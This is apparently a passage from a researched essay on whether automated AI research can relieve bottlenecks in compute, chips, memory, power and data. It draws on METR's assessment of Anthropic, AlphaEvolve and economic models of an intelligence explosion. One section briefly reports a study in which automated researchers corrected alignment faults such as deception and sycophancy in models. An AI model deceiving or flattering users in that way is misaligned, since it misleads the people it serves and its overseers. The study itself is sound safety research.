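AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Human designers checked the change, and Google built it into a later generation. By May 2026 the company was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design.

An older Google system, AlphaChip, arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google's engineers reported in 2021 that it could do in hours what took people weeks or months. They said it placed 25 blocks in the TPU generation announced in 2024, with connecting wires 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. But a group at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older methods often did better. Google replied that the group had not trained the system beforehand and had given it too little computing power.

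Even if Google is right, a better layout makes each chip more useful but doesn't increase the number of chips factories produce. It also takes longer to have an effect than an improved AI system does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

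The start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve on software that simulates how light prints patterns on a chip, and the software became several times faster. This is closer to chip manufacturing, but it speeds up the simulations, not the printing.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Results for single programs don't show whether AI research as a whole has become faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusions.

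METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

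METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors also mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This result is some of the best evidence so far for the claim that more research brings faster progress. If computing power had been a strict bottleneck, extra research labour from AI would have added nothing until Anthropic had more chips. But the result doesn't show that AI removed any particular lag, because the index measures what the finished models can do, not the state of each input.

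The evidence most relevant to bottlenecks is not public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers cannot see the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have been direct evidence of where its effort went.

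A large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in research progress. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But if researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that coding cannot replace, eliminating coding time would only double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR makes this kind of argument.

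Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old rate. This is partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI has not sped up the supply of computing power as much. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well.

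People's own reports that AI speeds up their work are weak evidence by themselves. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but changes in who took part had made its newer data unreliable (METR 2026). METR (2026) also criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

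### Fixing measurable failures and judging proposals

AI systems have made faster progress on research whose results can be clearly scored than on deciding what research to do. Studies of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, show this contrast.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and gave them ten faults to correct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, an automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next. It had to correct the fault without damaging the model's general abilities.

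The automated researchers' best methods substantially reduced the faults, and also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the automated researchers' best methods beat theirs. Starting the automated researchers with human ideas did not help.

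Chen and colleagues chose this problem partly because a shortage of researchers' time was slowing progress on it, and partly because public benchmarks could measure success. They contrasted it with tasks where a person has to judge the answer and might miss a mistake. The study therefore supports the claim that research effort goes to bottlenecks, but ease of measurement also influenced the choice.

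*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about once in 25 attempts, so the result is modest evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

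Other evidence is less discouraging. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI had generated from their papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

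Poor judgement may therefore stem partly from a shortage of suitable data. Evans needed thousands of scientists to supply the ratings, whereas a program can score a new kernel thousands of times without human input. Experts can also be wrong, and it can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

Training data in general shows the same pattern. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support current progress beyond about 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments.

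### Shortages of packaging, memory and power

Physical shortages are a useful comparison because buyers and suppliers can observe them without knowing what happens inside an AI company. In 2023 the main bottleneck in making AI chips was *advanced packaging*, which joins a processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a common base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, did most of this work. That September its chairman, Mark Liu, said it would take about a year and a half to catch up with demand.

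TSMC added production lines and in 2024 bought a display-panel factory to convert. In January 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that packaging capacity had roughly quadrupled in less than two years but was still a bottleneck. Demand had grown too, and progress in chip design had added to the shortage because Nvidia's newest chips needed a more complex kind of packaging.

High-bandwidth memory also became scarce. In May 2024 the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had sold its whole output for that year and nearly all of the next year's. Manufacturers then moved production away from ordinary memory, which became scarce in late 2025. In late 2026 Android Authority reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI orders and supply agreements were taking about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected shipments of phones and computers to fall again in 2027.

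By 2025 some companies had chips they could not plug in. In 2024 the utility that serves Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, had said that the biggest new centres might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a lack of finished buildings with power, not of chips.

| Shortage | When it became severe | Time needed to add supply | State in late 2026 |
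|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | 2023 | under two years to quadruple capacity | still limits growth |
| Memory | 2024 for high-bandwidth, late 2025 for ordinary | two years or more for a new factory | severe |
| Grid connections | 2024–25 | up to seven years in Northern Virginia | severe in several regions |

None of these shortages had ended by late 2026, although companies' main complaint had changed. In November, according to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency listed delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on data centres.

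Companies eased these bottlenecks mostly through construction and substitution. TSMC built and converted factories, and memory makers took capacity from other customers. Some data-centre owners avoided the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, ran gas turbines at its Memphis site in 2024 while it waited for a larger supply. Research helped mainly through better chips and programs like FlashAttention, which reduced the memory or electricity each calculation needed. Companies used much of the saving to run more AI.

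AI has played a small part in relieving the power shortage. AlphaEvolve's power-flow model could help operators make better use of an existing grid, but someone still has to build new lines and substations. In April 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the largest American grid, announced a project to use AI on applications to connect new power plants. The application process was holding back supply, but speeding it up shortens only one stage of the wait, because an approved plant still has to be built.

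### Where scientists use AI and where they need help

No AI developer has published figures for both how far each of its inputs lags and how much work goes into that input, but studies of scientists allow a similar comparison. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. The table compares figures from that study, as given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), with how 528 scientists ranked activities by importance to their results. The last column divides each task's share of sessions by its share of researchers' time, so a figure above 1 means the task makes up a larger share of Claude sessions than of researchers' time.

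| Task | Importance | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Sessions relative to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | first | 7.1% | 4.2% | 0.6 |
| Gathering data | second | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 |
| Analysing data | lower | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 |

Relative to the time they spent on each activity, scientists used Claude least for the ones they considered most important. Tasks that Anthropic rated in the top fifth for AI capability appeared about twice as often as the time spent on them would suggest, and four times as often in the company's coding tool. Scientists seem to be using AI for the tasks it does well rather than the ones that matter most.

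The comparison has weaknesses. An important activity may not be the one that limits output, since a scientist may already have more good ideas than time to test them. Scientists may also develop ideas during sessions that Anthropic classified as something else, and much data gathering is physical work. In a different sample, from Claude Science, a product for researchers, generating ideas accounted for 8% of sessions.

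In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. People may take on extra work because AI makes it easy. METR (2026) gives this as one reason a worker's speedup can exceed the increase in the value of the work.

If AI speeds up one stage of research, work can pile up at the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and to checking results.

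Suppose a laboratory forms 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8, so its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI raises these figures to 15 and 9, the laboratory produces 50% more hypotheses but only 12.5% more test results, and the backlog grows by 6 a month. The extra hypotheses are still useful if scientists can pick out the best ones to test, so the weak results on judging proposals matter more.

The survey measures what scientists believe about their backlogs, and most of the scientists surveyed do not work on AI. AI research experiments run on computers, so the next bottleneck there would more likely be research compute or human review than laboratory work.

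People have at least noticed the new bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the main question for policymakers is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. It is unknown whether research on validation has grown as fast as research on generating ideas.

Published successes do not show whether AI effort follows bottlenecks, because companies choose which results to announce. Google DeepMind's 2026 account of AlphaEvolve reports gains in fields from genetics to logistics but omits how many problems AlphaEvolve failed to solve and which problems engineers rejected because they could not write a test. If many of the unreported attempts concerned memory, packaging or electricity, effort did go to the scarce inputs but achieved little. If there were few such attempts, most of the effort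 went elsewhere.

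## Models and estimates of automated AI research with a lagging input

Economists have modeled what would happen if AI researchers became abundant while another input did not. The extra researchers might find ways around the shortage, or they might spend most of their time waiting for it to end. Much of this work concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own algorithms, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A developer then cannot end a shortage of computing power by buying more, so the outcome depends on how well research can make up for it.

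### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers' labour and research compute, using 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute per employee rose as its relative price fell.

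The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and employees was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee was about six times higher for each halving of the relative price of compute. On this estimate, the two inputs are good substitutes, so abundant AI researchers could keep making progress with a fixed amount of research compute.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

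A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a frontier model needs eight times as much compute as before. A company doubles its staff and runs the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Its compute per employee quadruples while the relative price of compute halves, which implies a σ of 2. But each frontier-sized experiment now costs four times as much, and the number of experiments per employee halves, which implies a σ of 0.5.

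The relevant figure depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research could improve the method. If AI researchers became good at such extrapolation, they would relieve the shortage of compute without adding chips.

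Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The two sources may define research compute differently, and a constant ratio of any size would give the same σ. But the figures for a single year differ so much that outsiders can hardly know whether the ratio stayed constant over ten years.

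The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated compute prices. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make the two inputs complements instead of substitutes.

If σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a constant human staff would have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

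### Dividing people and AI among complementary tasks

A developer could also run short of people if AI can do only some research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled a developer that divides a fixed human staff and a fixed amount of computing power among tasks to get the most research done. The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

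The tasks are complements. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. It is best to assign people to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread too thinly, some people move to the tasks it can do, until every task gets the same amount of work. The developer therefore always sends labour where it is scarcest, so in this respect the model assumes the direction claim.

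Let L be the human staff and X the AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers. With σ at 0.5, and as long as all the people work on tasks that AI cannot do, research output is

R = 1/[α²/X + (1 − α)²/L]

Once people start moving back to the automated tasks, output is L + X. In the table, L is 1, so output without AI is also 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | AI labour 9 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
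|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour multiplies output by no more than four, because the same people still have to do the other half. If AI labour equals the human staff, output stays at twice its original level, however many more tasks AI learns to do. Allocating the developer's resources well can raise output only up to these limits.

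Tadepalli therefore argues that a software intelligence explosion needs fast progress in both *capability*, the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency*, the work it does per unit of computing power. Each has to improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as a return to research. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, the return on efficiency is above 1, and each round of progress makes possible more research than the next round needs.

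Efficiency only just passes this test, with a return of 1.07. This comes from Tadepalli's central estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The return for capability is 3.45, which relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days.

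Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It would be too high if experiments need compute in proportion to the size of frontier models. It could also be too low, because an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher counts in the model only as a more efficient researcher.

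The model also does not let the developer choose to work on efficiency instead of capability, a choice that matters for the claim that bottlenecks direct invention. The developer can move labour between tasks, but efficiency and capability both improve automatically, at fixed rates, as the general level of AI technology rises. A real developer might do better than the model predicts if it could shift some research from capability, where returns are ample, to efficiency, where they are barely sufficient.

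### Diminishing returns and data

Chan and colleagues consider similar estimates for a company that has fully automated its research. They cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the return to research are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

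Companies have not fully automated research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that, to sustain an acceleration, a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

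Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising. Anthropic's staff have since raised their estimate to about 12 times, but newer models score higher too, so the gain per point may still be below 15%.

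Even an acceleration that passes this threshold may be temporary. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using 1 unit of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, but making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 1.01. Cunningham and colleagues call the early, rapid phase a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

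They expect AI to help less with new model architectures than with making finished models run faster, because new architectures cost much more to test. So AI researchers may let work on architectures lag, even if everyone in the company knows it does.

Data could be a similar constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as better-filtered training text. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but AI systems could also help design the practice tasks that models learn from. Others argue that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck.

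Better algorithms may also bring little benefit without more chips. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If this pattern continues, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less from new algorithms than past progress suggests.

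### Automating hardware research as well

The stock of chips can grow over several years. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help to design them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the different feedback loops add up, and progress keeps accelerating if the total exceeds 1. For example, if the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.7 and the loop through chips 0.4, the total is 1.1, so progress keeps accelerating even though neither loop would be enough alone.

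According to Chan and colleagues, a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues implies that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Automation has to be fast because each newly automated task must remove a constraint before the remaining constraints slow progress.

The strength of each loop does not show how long the loop takes. Cunningham and colleagues excluded the loops that run through revenue and new chips from their calculation, partly because those loops are slower.

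### Weak links and the pace of automation

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Davidson's result with the simulations of Jones and Tonetti, who expect bottlenecks to make any acceleration gradual. Jones and Tonetti modelled the whole American economy, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, so the tasks that people still do are severe weak links.

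The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. If AI became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, roughly the share that goes to people doing cognitive jobs, GDP would rise by only about 18%. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used the model to project two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a May 2026 talk, Jones put growth in the faster scenario at 13% by 2040.

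The two simulations differ in how quickly machines take over the weak links. In both, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak link, and for decades growth is about the same whether or not that ever happens.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier draft, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves productivity on all tasks at once. Researchers in the model therefore cannot target a bottleneck, although in practice they would have an intense incentive to do so. The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot specifically improve itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. The essay admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

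The objection about directed research is a good one, and Jones himself says in his talk that weak links earn high returns, which supports it. But adding directed research would not necessarily remove the weak links. In Acemoglu's model, research directed at a scarce input closes only part of the gap, or none of it.

The essay also questions whether data from the past 40 years or more can show how fast AI will automate work. Jones and Tonetti's historical record ends in 2023, before AI agents did much. If general-purpose robots arrive by about 2030, as some forecasters expect, human labour would stop being the main weak link decades earlier than in the slower simulation. Energy or materials might then limit growth instead. Jones and Tonetti's faster case allows for rapid automation, but it bases the pace on computers, which improved quickly without learning new kinds of work by themselves.

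### What redirected effort could gain

None of these models lets a developer choose which of its inputs to improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change among the features they have yet to add. A small calculation can show why this choice matters. All its numbers are assumptions, not forecasts.

Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of two inputs, algorithms and compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Both inputs start at 1. If algorithms double every year and compute grows by 25% a year, then after five years algorithms are at 32, compute is at 3.05 and output is at 5.6. With that much compute, output could not exceed 6.1, however good the algorithms were.

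If the developer moves some of its AI researchers from algorithms to compute, so that algorithms improve by only 60% a year, the result depends on how much faster compute then grows.

| Growth of algorithms | Growth of compute | Output after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 25% a year | 5.6 |
| 60% | 25% | 4.7 |
| 60% | 31% | 5.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 7.1 |
| 60% | 60% | 10.5 |

If compute responds fully and also grows by 60% a year, output nearly doubles, from 5.6 to 10.5. If compute does not respond at all, the developer loses by redirecting its researchers. To break even, it needs compute growth to rise from 25% to about 31%.

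Delay also reduces the gain. Suppose the researchers' work on compute has no effect for three years, perhaps because it requires building a factory, and compute then grows by 60% a year. Output after five years is 6.8 instead of 10.5. At the end of the third year it is 2.6, compared with 3.1 if the developer had left its researchers where they were, and a company in a close race might not accept that shortfall.

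σ matters just as much. At a σ of 1, redirecting the researchers raises output only from 9.9 to 10.5, even if compute responds fully. At a σ of 2, it lowers output from 13.7 to 10.5, because better algorithms can easily replace the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore imply opposite policies on redirecting researchers.

Computing capacity has recently grown much faster than 25% a year because companies have bought so many chips. The example is closer to a future in which money or electricity runs short.

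### The case for faster relief

Farmers with exhausted soil had to wait for chemists, but AI systems have skills that transfer more easily between fields. A model with programming skills and some knowledge of chemistry and electrical engineering could move from work on training algorithms to chip design or data preparation without years of retraining. Cunningham and colleagues think such spillovers are possible, although they expect AI to become very good at narrow, easily checked work first.

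A developer can also reallocate AI labour quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company could expand a human department that fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers on its chips. Even a small part of that workforce would outnumber the human specialists working on most technical problems.

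Central direction should also help. Unlike an independent supplier, an AI developer benefits directly when one of its teams removes another team's constraint. Tadepalli's model reflects this by assuming that the developer divides its labour optimally. Real companies will do worse, since managers can misjudge which input is limiting them, but they do not have to persuade a separate firm to act.

Of these sources, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* comes closest to arguing that AI will remove bottlenecks because research will aim at them. Chan and colleagues think automated research could overcome the obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and want companies to report more data.

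### The case against

Some work takes a long time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take three months or more. A developer that needs the result of one run before designing the next can complete only about four runs a year, much as the builders of cotton pickers had to wait for each harvest. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much they can improve it this way. Research that needs physical experiments may take even longer.

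Large numbers of AI researchers would also duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ, on research effort. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. Copies of one model might duplicate more work than people do, because they have the same training and may all try the same idea first. But a central system could reduce this duplication by recording what each copy had tried.

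The lags that are hardest to remove may be in inputs the developer does not control, such as the chips, memory and electricity it buys from other companies, and permission to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. AI researchers could design a more efficient data centre, but that would not persuade neighbours who object to having one at all.

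Jones is the most pessimistic about speed. He argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the feedback is strong enough yet for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they do not rule one out in the near future. Their main worry about compute is that several shortages could arise at once, since better algorithms may need larger training runs, more researchers may need more experiments, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for both.
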